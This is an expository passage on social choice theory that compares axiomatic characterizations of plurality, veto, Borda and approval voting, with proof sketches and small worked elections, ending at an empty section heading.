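| Candidate | Votes, if each voter names a favourite | Rejections, if each voter names the worst |
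|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 66 |
| B | 33 | 0 |
| C | 33 | 34 |

Plurality elects A and veto elects B. Each is the only rule that satisfies May's axioms for its own type of ballot, so the axioms don't determine whether A or B should win. Someone who thinks B should win (she beats A by 66 to 34 and C by 67 to 33) will object to asking voters only for their favourites, and the theorem is no reason to drop that objection.

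Goodin and List accept this, but reply that changing the ballot means changing the rules for millions of voters, while changing the count may affect only a few hundred officials, so it is worth knowing the best way to count the ballots a country already uses. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but their theorem excludes only other ways to count single-name ballots, not the use of a different ballot. Many familiar complaints about plurality concern information that a single-name ballot doesn't collect.

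On rankings, May's axioms are much less decisive. As Hansen (2009) recounts in *Kenneth O. May*, Kenneth Arrow objected that many methods satisfy them when there are more than two candidates, including plurality and adding up ranks. This doesn't contradict Goodin and List, because Arrow's remark was not limited to ballots with one name. The outcome also depends on how one extends positive responsiveness to rankings:

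- Holliday and Pacuit require a winner to become the sole winner only when a voter moves her from last place to first. Plurality, veto and Borda all satisfy this version.
- Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, require more. If a winning candidate overtakes a rival on one ballot, she must still win and that rival must not. Every scoring rule that gives strictly more points for each higher place satisfies this, but plurality and veto fail. Suppose A and B tie under plurality and a voter changes C, B, A to C, A, B. The number of first places stays the same, so the tie remains. Under veto, a change from B, A, C to A, B, C has no effect either.

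Both papers then add axioms that lead away from scoring rules. Horan and colleagues require that removing losing candidates leaves the winners unchanged. If a candidate beats every rival head to head and no voter is indifferent between candidates, any rule that satisfies a slightly stronger version of their axioms elects only that candidate. Holliday and Pacuit add several axioms, including one about new voters and one about spoilers. With three candidates, their axioms imply that the winner must be among those selected by Minimax, the rule that elects whoever has the smallest worst head-to-head defeat. Both approaches elect B in Fishburn's example.

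Ceron and Gonzalez (2019), in *A characterization of Approval Voting without the approval balloting assumption*, point out another difficulty with fixing the ballot first: similar principles can support competing rules on different ballots, so an argument for one rule easily becomes an argument for another.

### Endorsement rules

In the published article, Ceron and Gonzalez allow a ballot to be anything, such as a name, a set, a ranking or a list of grades. They impose reinforcement and two other axioms.

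Unbiasedness combines anonymity and neutrality. If we rename the candidates in any election and replace the voters with any equally large group, the new voters must be able to cast ballots that produce the renamed result. The same ballots must also produce the renamed result for every subset of the voters. For example, if some of the original voters would have elected A by themselves, their replacements must elect A's counterpart by themselves.

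The other axiom, "no single voter overrides", requires that when one voter joins an electorate, at least one of the previous winners still wins. The new voter may still break or create a tie.

The first theorem is that the rules satisfying all three axioms are exactly the endorsement rules. Under an endorsement rule, each ballot counts as a set of endorsed candidates, and the candidates endorsed most often win. If a voter can endorse some set of candidates, she can also endorse any other set of the same size.

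An endorsement rule is therefore defined by the ballot sizes it permits. With *m* candidates, plurality permits only size 1, and approval voting permits every size from 1 to *m* − 1. Permitting size *m* as well would not change who wins, because endorsing every candidate has the same effect as a blank ballot. Ceron and Gonzalez do not discuss veto, but it fits their definition with size *m* − 1, because rejecting one candidate is equivalent to endorsing all the others.

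With three candidates, the only ballot sizes that matter are 1 and 2. Allowing only size 1 gives plurality, allowing only size 2 gives veto, and allowing both gives approval voting. These are the only endorsement rules for three candidates, apart from the trivial rule that always elects everyone. With four candidates there are seven nontrivial rules, including one in which every voter endorses exactly two candidates.

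The theorem allows even unreasonable readings of the ballots. A rule could count the ranking A, B, C as an endorsement of C, or count the same ballot differently depending on the voter's age. Under the first reading, electing the candidate with the most last places is a form of plurality. One more axiom excludes these readings. If the ballots are rankings and, when there is only one voter, that voter's top candidate must be the only winner, the rule is ordinary plurality. Likewise, if every candidate except that voter's bottom choice must win, the rule is veto.

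### How the proof works

Every endorsement rule satisfies "no single voter overrides", because a new voter adds at most one endorsement to any candidate's total. If she endorses some of the current winners, those candidates win. If she endorses none of them, another candidate can tie with them but not overtake them, so all the current winners still win.

The harder direction starts with any rule that satisfies the three axioms. A ballot "endorses" the candidates it would elect if it were the only ballot. The proof shows, by induction on the number of voters, that the candidates with the most endorsements always win. With one voter, this is true by definition.

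Suppose the rule elects the candidates with the most endorsements in every electorate of *n* voters, and consider an electorate of *n* + 1. If some voter endorses a candidate who would win without her, then by reinforcement the winners are the candidates she endorses who would win without her. These candidates also have the most endorsements, because they had the highest total without her ballot and each gains one from it.

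In the remaining case, every voter endorses only candidates who would lose without her, and reinforcement doesn't directly settle the result. The simplest example has three candidates and two voters, one endorsing A and the other B. A wins when only the first voter is present, so A must still win after the second is added, by the axiom "no single voter overrides". B must also win, because we can add the voters in the other order.

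If A and B have one endorsement each, C must lose. Suppose instead that all three candidates won. By reinforcement, adding a voter who endorses C would then make C the sole winner. By unbiasedness, one endorsement each for A and C would also elect all three, and adding a voter who endorses B would make B the sole winner. But both cases end with the same three ballots, so they cannot have different winners.

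When three voters endorse A, B and C respectively, all three candidates should tie. Suppose instead that only A and B win. Two more voters, one endorsing B and one endorsing C, would elect B and C by themselves. B is the only winner the two groups share, so B alone wins when all five vote together. Without the original voter who endorsed B, the other two original voters elect A and C. The only winner they share with the additional pair is C, so C alone wins among these four. Adding the fifth voter back therefore changes the winner from C to B, which the axiom "no single voter overrides" forbids.

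The general proof uses the same device. If the rule leaves out a candidate with as many endorsements as a winner, Ceron and Gonzalez construct a separate electorate that elects exactly those two. Merging the two electorates turns the omission into a case where one voter replaces the sole winner. To show that candidates with fewer endorsements lose, they pair the electorate with a copy in which two candidates swap names, then regroup the voters, much as in the argument that excluded C.

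### Why Borda is not an endorsement rule

The Borda rule satisfies reinforcement and unbiasedness, so it must fail the axiom "no single voter overrides", as an example with two voters shows. A single voter who ranks A, B, C elects A. If a second voter ranks B, C, A, the totals are 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, so the second voter has replaced the only winner, A, with B. Under plurality, the same two ballots produce a tie between A and B. Under veto, the first voter elects A and B, and the second rejects A, which leaves B as the sole winner. Veto satisfies the axiom here because B was already among the winners.

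The same two ballots show that every rule between plurality and veto violates this axiom. With the score vector (1, *t*, 0) and *t* strictly between 0 and 1, the first voter elects A alone. After the second voter joins, A has 1 point, B has 1 + *t* and C has *t*, so B wins alone. Of the rules in this range, only plurality and veto satisfy the axiom, although all of them satisfy reinforcement.

Voting rules differ in how much one ballot can change a close race. Under plurality and veto, one ballot changes the gap between two candidates by at most one point, and a lead is always at least one point, so one ballot can't reverse it. Under Borda with three candidates, one ballot can change the gap by two points, so it can turn a one-point lead for A into a one-point lead for B. The same can happen when voters grade candidates on a scale with more than two grades.

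Ceron and Gonzalez present the axiom as a democratic principle that stops one voter from overruling the majority. This overstates Borda's failure, because a ballot can replace the sole winner only when her lead is already very small. A supporter of Borda could also defend electing B alone in the two-voter example, since both voters rank B first or second and one of them ranks A last. The axiom forbids this result because it does not let second places count in that way.

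### Opposite opinions and refinement

Ceron and Gonzalez single out approval voting by adding two axioms about which ballots voters can cast. Opposite opinions requires that, whatever ballot one voter casts, any other voter can cast a ballot that combines with it to produce a tie among all the candidates. Refinement requires that a voter who can endorse a set of candidates can also endorse any nonempty subset of it. Their second theorem is that approval voting is the only rule that satisfies these two axioms and the three from the first theorem.

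The proof moves from a plurality ballot to a veto ballot and then to approval ballots. Refinement and unbiasedness imply that a voter can endorse A alone. By opposite opinions, another voter can cancel this ballot, and under an endorsement rule she can do so only by endorsing everyone except A. Refinement then allows her to endorse any nonempty set that leaves out A. Since A could have been any candidate, voters can endorse any nonempty set except possibly the full one, which is approval voting. The 2019 version by Ceron and Gonzalez assumed that any electorate can elect any nonempty set of candidates, whereas here this follows from the other axioms.

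The same axioms separate plurality from veto. We derive the results for veto from the definitions, since Ceron and Gonzalez do not state them. The table assumes at least three candidates and no blank ballots.

| Rule | Candidates each voter endorses | Opposite opinions | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | One | Fails | Holds |
| Veto | All but one | Fails | Fails |
| Approval voting | Any number | Holds | Holds |

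Two endorsement ballots cancel only if every candidate appears on exactly one of them or both endorse everyone. Under plurality, two ballots endorse at most two candidates, so with three or more candidates at least one has no endorsements. Under veto, two ballots reject at most two candidates, and any candidate whom neither voter rejects is endorsed twice. With three candidates, if the first voter rejects C, the second can make A or B the sole winner or leave them tied, but she cannot make C tie for first. Under approval voting, the second voter can cancel the first ballot by approving exactly the candidates the first voter did not.

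Plurality satisfies refinement because a set with one member has no smaller nonempty subset. Veto fails because, with three candidates, a voter who rejects C endorses both A and B and cannot endorse A alone. This is a substantive complaint against veto, since a voter who cares only about electing A cannot express that preference. With two candidates, both differences disappear because rejecting one candidate means endorsing the other.

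A defender of plurality can reasonably question the opposite opinions axiom. Cancelling a vote for A completely takes *m* − 1 other voters, one for each remaining candidate. But a voter who wants to stop A from beating B can restore the balance between the two by voting for B, and it isn't obvious why she should also be able to restore it for every other pair.

Borda satisfies the "opposite opinions" axiom because a second voter can reverse the first voter's ranking and give every candidate the same total. Among the three-candidate scoring vectors (1, *t*, 0), only Borda's *t* = 1/2 allows this. The "no single voter overrides" axiom allows only *t* = 0 (plurality) and *t* = 1 (veto), so none of these rules can satisfy both axioms. Approval voting can satisfy both because voters choose how many candidates to endorse.

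Neither of the two new axioms is enough by itself. Ceron and Gonzalez describe a "for/against" rule, which lets each voter either endorse one candidate or reject one. It satisfies opposite opinions because a vote against A cancels a vote for A. With four or more candidates it fails refinement, since a voter who rejects D cannot endorse just A and B. With three candidates, rejecting one has the same effect as endorsing the other two, so voters can express every useful approval ballot and the rule is approval voting.

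Whether plurality satisfies refinement also depends on whether voters can cast blank ballots, even though these never change the winner. Some countries allow a blank or "none of the above" vote. Ceron and Gonzalez cite India, where officials count such votes but they do not affect the result. A lone blank ballot leaves all the candidates tied, so formally it endorses everyone. If plurality allows blank ballots, refinement requires that voters can also endorse any two candidates, which they can't do under plurality, so plurality fails. Opposite opinions doesn't have this weakness, because plurality and veto fail it with or without blank ballots.

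## Using only the top or only the bottom of a ranking

Every scoring rule, including the composite ones, satisfies anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement. The most direct way to narrow these rules down to plurality or veto is to restrict which part of each ballot can affect the result. Suppose voters submit complete rankings of at least three candidates. A rule is tops-only if reordering the candidates below first place, on any number of ballots, never changes the winners, and bottoms-only if the same holds for reordering the candidates above last place.

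### From tops-only to plurality

*A characterization of the plurality rule* (Sekiguchi 2012) proves that plurality is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, tops-only and faithfulness. On complete rankings, faithfulness means that if there is only one voter, her first choice is the only winner.

Young's theorem reduces the problem to finding the scores. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each candidate has one first, one second and one third place, so all three tie whatever the scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are. Now the first voter changes her ballot to A, C, B. Her first choice is the same, so a tops-only rule must still declare a three-way tie. But the totals are now:

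| Candidate | Total score |
|---|---|
| A | *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ |
| B | *s*₁ + 2*s*₃ |
| C | *s*₁ + 2*s*₂ |

These are equal only if *s*₂ = *s*₃. With *m* candidates, we start from a cycle of *m* voters and swap two neighbouring candidates below first place on one ballot. The candidates stay tied only if the two places have the same score. Repeating this for every pair of neighbouring places below first shows that all these places have equal scores.

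Three possibilities remain, and they give different results when a single voter ranks A, B, C. If first place is worth more than the other places, A wins. If all places are worth the same, all three candidates tie. If first place is worth less than the others, B and C tie for the win. Only the first case, plurality, satisfies faithfulness.

The argument also works without continuity, when the rule may be a composite scoring rule. The three-voter cycle gives a tie under every scoring vector in the rule's list, and the tie must remain under every vector after the swap, so each vector gives equal scores to all positions below first. The first vector that isn't constant therefore compares the candidates' numbers of first places, and any later vector can only compare the same numbers. Goto's proof uses the same step.

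None of the five axioms is redundant. Borda satisfies all of them except tops-only, and the rule that always produces a tie satisfies all except faithfulness. Giving some voters more weight than others violates only anonymity, and multiplying the candidates' first-place counts by unequal positive weights violates only neutrality. Union-of-the-tops, the rule that elects every candidate with at least one first place, violates only reinforcement. If a voter who puts A first joins two others, one who puts A first and one who puts B first, reinforcement requires A alone to win, but this rule elects both A and B.

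Sekiguchi's theorem strengthens an earlier result by Yeh, who showed in 2008 that plurality is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, tops-only and Pareto efficiency (Gassi and Steffen, 2024, *Multi-winner rules analogous to the Plurality rule*). Pareto efficiency requires that a Pareto-dominated candidate never win. It implies faithfulness because, with only one voter, that voter's first choice dominates every other candidate.

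Faithfulness doesn't imply efficiency. The scoring rule for four candidates with the vector (3, 2, 2, 0) is faithful because first place earns the most points. Suppose one voter ranks C, A, B, D and another ranks D, A, B, C. A and B get 4 points each, and C and D get 3 each, so B is among the winners although both voters prefer A to B.

Sekiguchi therefore assumes less than Yeh. Efficiency restricts the result for any number of voters, whereas faithfulness applies only when there is a single voter, and hardly anyone would dispute it in that case. A critic of plurality is thus most likely to reject tops-only or reinforcement.

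### Plurality with a fixed number of voters

Reinforcement matters little for a committee whose membership never changes. *Characterizing plurality rule on a fixed population* (Jerry Kelly and Shaofang Qi, 2016) characterizes plurality for this case using anonymity, neutrality, tops-only and a monotonicity condition.

With three voters and three candidates, we can count how much each axiom contributes. Under anonymity and tops-only, the result depends only on the numbers of first places, which can be 3, 0, 0 or 2, 1, 0 or 1, 1, 1 in some order. Neutrality then leaves the following options:

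- If A has all three first places, B and C are in the same position. The winners can be A alone, the pair B and C, or all three candidates, which gives 3 options.
- If A has two first places and B has one, any of the 7 nonempty sets of candidates can win.
- If each candidate has one first place, all three must tie.

So there are 3 × 7 = 21 rules.

Weak monotonicity requires that a winner who rises on a ballot, while the other candidates keep their order, still wins. Weak monotonicity and efficiency together do not single out plurality. If A has all three first places, efficiency requires A to win alone. If A has two and B has one, C cannot win, because a tops-only rule must give the same result as when every voter ranks C last, and efficiency excludes C in that case. The winners are then A, B or both, and weak monotonicity excludes electing B alone, since B would lose after taking a first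 place from A. This leaves two rules, plurality and union-of-the-tops.

Positive responsiveness, the stronger condition in May's theorem, leaves only plurality. A tops-only rule uses only the top name in each ranking, so Goodin and List's theorem extends this conclusion to any number of voters and candidates.

### From bottoms-only to veto

Kurihara proved the corresponding result for veto in *A simple characterization of the anti-plurality rule* (2018). Veto is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, bottoms-only and averseness. On complete rankings, averseness means that when there is only one voter, that voter's last choice does not win.

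The scores follow as before, except that the first voter in the three-voter cycle now changes A, B, C to B, A, C. Her last choice is the same, so the candidates must still tie, which requires *s*₁ = *s*₂. With more candidates, all places above last must have equal scores. When there is only one voter, the winners are then all the candidates, all but her last choice, or only her last choice. Averseness allows only the result where all but her last choice win, so last place must score lower than the other places.

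Averseness is weaker than faithfulness, and plurality satisfies it too. It could also replace faithfulness in Sekiguchi's theorem. With a single voter, a tops-only scoring rule elects only her first choice, all the other candidates, or all the candidates. Averseness rules out the last two outcomes because they include her last choice. The two characterizations can therefore share four axioms and differ only in whether the fifth is tops-only or bottoms-only.

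Faithfulness could not replace averseness in Kurihara's theorem. When there is only one voter, a faithful rule must elect her first choice, which is A if her ranking is ABC and B if it is BAC. Both rankings have C at the bottom, so a bottoms-only rule must give the same result for both and cannot be faithful.

Veto also follows from axioms that do not mention last places. They apply to rules that can be used on any subset of the candidates, with voters keeping their rankings of those who remain. Besides anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement, there are three conditions:

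- Individual-equality independence: replacing a voter's ballot with one that would elect the same candidates if she were the only voter does not change the result.
- Single-agent monotonicity: with one voter and two candidates, the candidate she prefers wins alone.
- Single-agent expansion: with one voter and at least two candidates, adding someone she prefers to all of them adds the newcomer to the winners and removes nobody.

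If a single voter ranks A, B, C, D and only C and D are running, C wins. Adding B makes B and C the winners, and then adding A makes A, B and C the winners. In general, a single voter elects everyone except her last choice, so the rule satisfies averseness. Two ballots with the same last choice therefore elect the same candidates when cast alone, and individual-equality independence makes them interchangeable in any electorate. This means the rule is bottoms-only, so by Kurihara's theorem it is veto.

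Plurality satisfies every one of these axioms except single-agent expansion. When B joins C and D, plurality elects B alone, so C no longer wins. Someone looking for the best candidate will think C should stop winning when a better candidate is available, but someone drawing up a list of acceptable candidates may disagree.

The rules also differ in their effect on voters. Plurality gives as many voters as possible their favourite, which resembles Jeremy Bentham's principle of the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Veto leaves as few voters as possible with the result they like least. Neither requires measuring how happy or unhappy anyone is.

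### Reversing every ballot

The veto winners are the candidates who come last under plurality when every voter reverses her ballot, because reversing a ballot turns its last place into a first place. In the nine-voter election used earlier, A, B and C have 5, 0 and 4 last places. These become first places when the ballots are reversed, so B, the veto winner on the original ballots, comes last under plurality.

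If rules ranked all the candidates, we could turn any theorem about plurality into one about veto by reversing both the ballots and the outcome. But a rule that returns only winners gives no order to reverse. If we reverse only the ballots in Sekiguchi's theorem, anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement stay the same, tops-only becomes bottoms-only, and faithfulness becomes the requirement that when there is only one voter, that voter's last choice is the sole winner. The resulting theorem is true, but it characterizes not veto but the rule that elects the candidate with the most last places.

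To characterize veto, one must replace the reversed form of faithfulness with averseness, and the result needs its own proof. That proof is easy here because Young's theorem allows scores in any order, but an axiom about winners can change its meaning completely when reversal turns winners into losers.

Llamazares and Peña (2015), in *Scoring rules and social choice properties*, prove which scoring rules treat the two directions alike. Reversal symmetry requires that reversing every ballot reverse the ranking of the candidates by total score. A scoring rule satisfies it exactly when the drops in score between neighbouring places are the same read from the top or from the bottom. (They credit the result to Donald Saari and Steven Barney, who published it in 2003 without an explicit proof.)

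Plurality's scores drop only after first place, and veto's drop only before last place. Reversal therefore turns each rule into the other, so both fail the reversal condition. With three candidates, reversal turns the scoring vector (1, *t*, 0) into (1, 1 − *t*, 0), so only Borda's vector, with *t* = 1/2, stays the same.

In the nine-voter election, plurality and veto both violate reversal symmetry. Plurality elects A with 4 first places, and after every voter reverses her ballot it elects A again, with 5. Veto elects B both times, because B has the fewest last places before the reversal (0) and after it (2). A has the most first places and the most last places, but plurality counts only the first places. B has few of either, and veto ignores how few voters rank B first because it counts only last places.

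### Why only plurality is Pareto efficient

If every voter ranks A first, B second and C last, plurality elects only A, but veto elects both A and B because no voter ranks either of them last. Every voter prefers A to B, so veto violates Pareto efficiency.

With three candidates, no bottoms-only rule is efficient. When all voters rank A, B, C, an efficient rule must elect A alone, and when they all rank B, A, C, it must elect B alone. The last places are the same in both elections, so a bottoms-only rule must give the same result. Plurality, a tops-only rule, is efficient. It never elects a dominated candidate, because such a candidate has no first places and some other candidate has at least one.

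Veto has a different guarantee, the mirror image of efficiency. If every voter prefers one candidate to another, the preferred candidate has no last places, so she never finishes last, even in a tie. Plurality lacks this guarantee. If all voters rank A first, B second and C third, then B and C tie for last with no first places, although everyone prefers B to C.

The *k*-approval rules give one point to each of the first *k* candidates on a ballot. They range from plurality (*k* = 1) to veto (*k* = *m* − 1, where *m* is the number of candidates). Unlike in approval voting, every voter must support the same number of candidates. Llamazares and Peña show that plurality is the only efficient rule among them. If all voters submit the same ranking, the first *k* candidates tie, so when *k* is at least 2 the winners include a dominated candidate, one that every voter ranks below some other candidate.

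Llamazares and Peña also give an exact test for all scoring rules whose points never rise down the ballot. Such a rule is efficient exactly when no two places share a score or the average score of all places exceeds the highest score that two neighbouring places share. If A dominates B, then A has at least as many points as B on every ballot, so B can win only if their scores are equal on every ballot. This is impossible if no two places share a score. Otherwise, B's average score per ballot is at most the highest shared score. But a winner must have at least the average score of all places, since otherwise some other candidate would have a higher total. B therefore cannot win if that average exceeds the highest shared score. For every other case, Llamazares and Peña construct an election showing that the rule is inefficient.

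For plurality, the shared score is 0 and the average is 1/*m*, so the rule passes. For veto, the shared score is 1 and the average is (*m* − 1)/*m*, so it fails. With four candidates, a rule with the vector (1, *t*, *t*, 0) passes only when *t* is below 1/2, so the earlier vector (3, 2, 2, 0), which has *t* = 2/3, fails. Giving several places the same score therefore makes a rule inefficient only when that score is high.

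Under veto, a dominated candidate can win only in a tie with every candidate who dominates her. Breaking ties by Borda score would prevent her from winning, because a candidate who dominates her always has a higher Borda score. The combined rule is therefore efficient, and it still satisfies anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement. But it violates bottoms-only, because Borda scores depend on the whole ranking.

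These ties are common in small committees. If three people choose among six candidates, at least three candidates receive no last-place votes, and veto elects all of them. Drawing lots among the winners could select a candidate whom all three voters rank below another winner. In a large election with few candidates, such ties are much less likely.

Whether a voting rule should be efficient also depends on the purpose of the vote. Sato, in *Informational requirements of social choice rules*, notes that a group may want a set of satisfactory options instead of the best one. Everyone may prefer A to B and still find B satisfactory, so it need not be a flaw that veto can select B. This defence does not apply when the group must fill a single post.

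### Does tops-only justify plurality or describe it?

A critic can object that tops-only assumes most of what it is supposed to prove. Someone who thinks second choices should count will reject it immediately. Only three scoring rules satisfy it: plurality, the rule that elects the candidates with the fewest first places, and the rule that always declares a tie. Faithfulness is then needed only to exclude the last two.

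Dictatorship and union-of-the-tops also satisfy the axiom, so it is not equivalent to plurality. But these examples don't give a critic any reason to disregard most of the ballot. In *Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences* (2018), Kelly and Qi show how much disregarding it can rule out. Suppose one voter ranks A immediately above B and another ranks B immediately above A. Their axiom, balancedness, requires that the result stay the same if both voters swap these two candidates.

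Plurality and veto both violate it:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Plurality | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A, B, C | C, B, A | A, C, B | A | A, B and C |
| After | B, A, C | C, A, B | A, C, B | A, B and C | A |

A falls from first to second on one ballot and rises from last to second on another. Only the fall affects the plurality scores, and only the rise affects the veto scores. Under Borda, the two changes cancel, so the totals stay at 4, 2 and 3.

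Kelly and Qi prove that with at least three voters and three candidates, a rule that is both tops-only and balanced must give the same result in every election where the voters do not all have the same first choice. Because the rule is tops-only, we can rearrange the lower places on any ballot without changing the result. This lets us set up a swap that changes one voter's first choice while the compensating swap happens lower on another ballot. Repeating these steps turns any such election into any other without changing the result. The method does not work when every voter ranks A first, because the compensating swap requires a voter who ranks someone above A.

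Efficiency makes the combination impossible. If some voters rank A first and B second, and the rest rank B first and A second, only A and B can win. In similar elections, only B and C can win, or only A and C. No candidate belongs to all three pairs, so these elections cannot all have the same result.

This theorem shows that anyone who accepts tops-only and efficiency must reject balancedness. It does not refute tops-only, because balancedness is also open to dispute. Balancedness gives a move from second place to first the same weight as a move from last to second-last. A supporter of plurality thinks that being someone's favourite matters more, so has no reason to accept balancedness.

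Sato answers the critic by deriving tops-only from a limit on information. If each voter sends a message containing only the information about her ranking that the rule uses, the size of the rule is the number of possible messages, added up over the voters. With five candidates, a full ranking requires 120 possible messages per voter, but plurality and veto require only 5.

Sato proves that every anonymous and neutral rule needs at least *m* messages per voter, unless its result never changes. Any rule that achieves this minimum depends only on which candidate each voter ranks in one fixed place, such as first, second or last. Weak monotonicity then excludes every place except first and last. For example, suppose a rule elects the candidate with the most second places, and three voters rank B, A, C; C, A, B; and A, B, C. A wins with two second places. If the first two voters move A to the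 top, A has no second places and loses to B.

A rule that uses only voters' last places cannot be efficient, so the rule must be tops-only. Sato shows that its winners always include the plurality winners but may include others, as under union-of-the-tops. Plurality is therefore the most selective rule of this kind and relies least on tie-breaking.

This is a real reason to look only at first places, but its strength depends on how hard it is to collect and count more information. Sato points to Japan, where the 2003 election result in the city of Kani was cancelled because of a hardware failure. But a ten-person committee choosing among five candidates can count full rankings in a few minutes. In this argument, minimizing information also takes absolute priority over any advantage that a slightly larger ballot might bring.

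Goodin and List avoid the problem by starting from ballots with only one name, which have no lower places to ignore. Other characterizations keep full rankings and derive the equal scores from conditions that are not stated in terms of first places. Merlin's examples involve deleting a dominated candidate or reshuffling the candidates below a winner. Veto can be derived similarly, from conditions about reshuffling the candidates above a winner or giving minorities a limited power to block. These conditions give a critic who rejects tops-only an independent reason to accept it, if they are more convincing than the axiom they replace.

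## Axioms that single out approval voting

Approval voting and the rule that splits one point among a voter's approved candidates both satisfy reinforcement. To single out approval voting, theorists need an axiom that gives each approval the same weight on short and long ballots, and they have found several that do this without mentioning ballot length.

From here on, a ballot is a nonempty set of approved candidates. The voter prefers every approved candidate to every other candidate, and is indifferent among the approved candidates and among the rest. Theorists call such preferences dichotomous. Faithfulness now means that with a single voter, exactly the candidates she approves win.

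### Cancellation and disjoint equality

Two axioms specify when ballots balance one another:

- Cancellation: if all candidates have the same number of approvals, they all win.
- Disjoint equality: if there are only two voters and they approve no candidate in common, the winners are all the candidates whom either voter approves.

Suppose there are three candidates, one voter approves A, and another approves B and C. Both axioms require a three-way tie. Nathan (2023), in *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting*, notes that the splitting rule violates both, because it gives A one point and B and C half a point each.

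Peter Fishburn published the first two characterizations of approval voting in the late 1970s. One uses reinforcement, faithfulness, cancellation and neutrality, and the other uses reinforcement, disjoint equality and neutrality. In 2006 Carlos Alós-Ferrer showed that reinforcement, faithfulness and cancellation are enough without neutrality. In a chapter of the *Handbook on Approval Voting* (Laslier and Sanver, 2010), Yongsheng Xu adds that disjoint equality can replace cancellation in this shorter list.

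Disjoint equality is easier to defend than cancellation because it applies only to electorates of two voters, while cancellation applies to electorates of any size. Given the other two axioms, cancellation implies disjoint equality.

- The last two voters give each candidate one approval, so by cancellation they elect everyone. By reinforcement, adding them to the first two voters doesn't change the result.
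- The first, second and fourth voters also give each candidate one approval, so adding them to the third voter doesn't change the result either.

Both additions produce the same four-voter electorate, so the first two voters together must elect the same candidates as the third voter alone. By faithfulness, those candidates are A and B. The same argument works for any two ballots with no candidate in common.

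None of the three axioms in Alós-Ferrer's theorem is redundant. A rule that always declares a tie violates only faithfulness, electing everyone with at least one approval violates only reinforcement, and the splitting rule violates only cancellation. (For this last case Xu's chapter offers a different rule, which elects a fixed candidate when all candidates have the same number of approvals, that number exceeds one, and nobody approves everyone. But it violates reinforcement as well. Two groups in which each candidate has one approval both produce a full tie, yet the merged group elects the fixed candidate alone.)

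### A proof by adding partners

*Approval Voting* (Peters, 2021) proves the version with disjoint equality by adding voters to an election. In the nine-voter election from the first section, four voters approve A, three approve C, and two approve both B and C, so C has five approvals and A has four. Suppose a rule that satisfies the three axioms elected A, alone or in a tie.

Suppose each voter gets a partner. The four who approve A get partners who approve only C, and the other five get partners who approve only A. No voter approves any candidate her partner approves, so by disjoint equality every pair elects A and C, and two pairs also elect B. By reinforcement, the eighteen voters together elect A and C.

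Of the nine partners, five approve A and four approve C. If we pair each voter who approves C with one who approves A, each of the four pairs elects both candidates. The remaining voter elects A alone, so the nine partners together elect A alone. If the original nine voters also elected A, reinforcement would make A the sole winner among all eighteen. But C also wins among the eighteen, so A cannot have won the original election.

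For any two candidates X and Y in any electorate, the partners are as follows:

| Voter approves | Partner approves |
|---|---|
| X but not Y | Y |
| Y but not X | X |
| Neither | X and Y |
| Both | No partner needed |

The enlarged electorate always elects both X and Y. If X has fewer approvals than Y, the partners elect X alone, so X cannot have won the original election. If X and Y have equally many approvals, the partners elect both. Electing X without Y in the original election would then exclude Y from the winners in the enlarged electorate, which is a contradiction. If everyone approves both, there are no partners, and both win by faithfulness and reinforcement. So the winners are exactly the candidates with the most approvals.

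### Why the theorems need not assume symmetry

Xu's chapter builds anonymity into the definition of a rule, as Myerson does. Peters's proof works even if the rule can depend on who cast which ballot, because faithfulness and disjoint equality apply to all voters alike. A dictatorship, for example, violates disjoint equality when the dictator and one other voter approve different candidates.

The same two axioms also treat all candidates alike, so neutrality follows. Fishburn's second theorem assumes neutrality and omits faithfulness, which the other axioms imply when there are at least three candidates. With three candidates, neutrality means that a lone voter who approves only A must elect A, or B and C, or all three, and the same holds for B with A and B swapped. If each of these voters alone elected the two candidates she does not approve, the two voters together would elect only C. If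 each alone elected all three, the two together would also elect all three. Disjoint equality requires them to elect A and B, so each alone must elect the candidate she approves. A lone voter who approves A and B must elect those two. If she elected C, alone or with the others, adding a voter who approves only C would make C the sole winner, but disjoint equality requires a three-way tie.

Leach and Powers point out that Alós-Ferrer's simpler argument assumes that voters can cast every possible approval ballot. Plurality ballots don't meet this assumption, because each voter names only one candidate. Suppose there are three candidates, and a vote for A gives A 2 points and B 1, a vote for B gives B 2 points and C 1, and a vote for C gives C 2 points and A 1. This rule satisfies reinforcement, faithfulness and cancellation, but it elects only B when A and B get one vote each. So with single-name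 ballots, one still has to assume neutrality to single out plurality.

Veto ballots don't have this problem. On a veto ballot, a voter approves all candidates but one. We can set aside groups of ballots that together reject each candidate once, until some candidate has no rejections left. By cancellation, each group elects every candidate, so removing it doesn't change the result. By faithfulness and reinforcement, the remaining ballots elect exactly the candidates that none of them rejects, and these are the candidates with the fewest rejections overall. Alós-Ferrer's three axioms, which characterize approval voting on approval ballots, therefore also characterize veto on veto ballots.

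### Approval winners and Condorcet winners

With dichotomous preferences, voters who approve both or neither of two candidates are indifferent between them. The margin of X over Y is therefore the number of voters who approve X but not Y minus the number who approve Y but not X, which equals X's approvals minus Y's. So the approval winners are exactly the candidates who beat or tie every rival head to head.

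A Condorcet winner may not exist when voters submit rankings, but with approval ballots there is always at least one candidate whom no rival beats. Approval voting also satisfies both reinforcement and Condorcet's principle, which conflict when voters submit rankings.

When preferences are dichotomous, plurality and veto can both fail to elect the candidate a majority prefers. Suppose three voters approve only A and four approve B and C. Under plurality, if the four split evenly between B and C, A wins by 3 votes to 2 and 2, although four of the seven voters prefer B to A. Now suppose four voters approve only A and three approve B and C. Under veto, if the four split their rejections evenly between B and C, A has 3 rejections and loses to B and C with 2 each, although a majority prefers A to either. Brams and Fishburn, in *Approval Voting*, prove that among voting systems with a single ballot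 and no rankings, only approval voting always elects a Condorcet winner when preferences are dichotomous.

Borda coincides with approval voting too, as Peters notes. One way to extend Borda to ballots with ties is to give each candidate a point for every candidate ranked below her and subtract a point for every candidate ranked above her. If a voter approves *k* of *m* candidates, each approved candidate gets *m* − *k* points and each of the others gets −*k*. The difference between these scores is *m* for every *k*, so the Borda totals put the candidates in the same order as their approval totals.

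### The catalogue of Brandl and Peters

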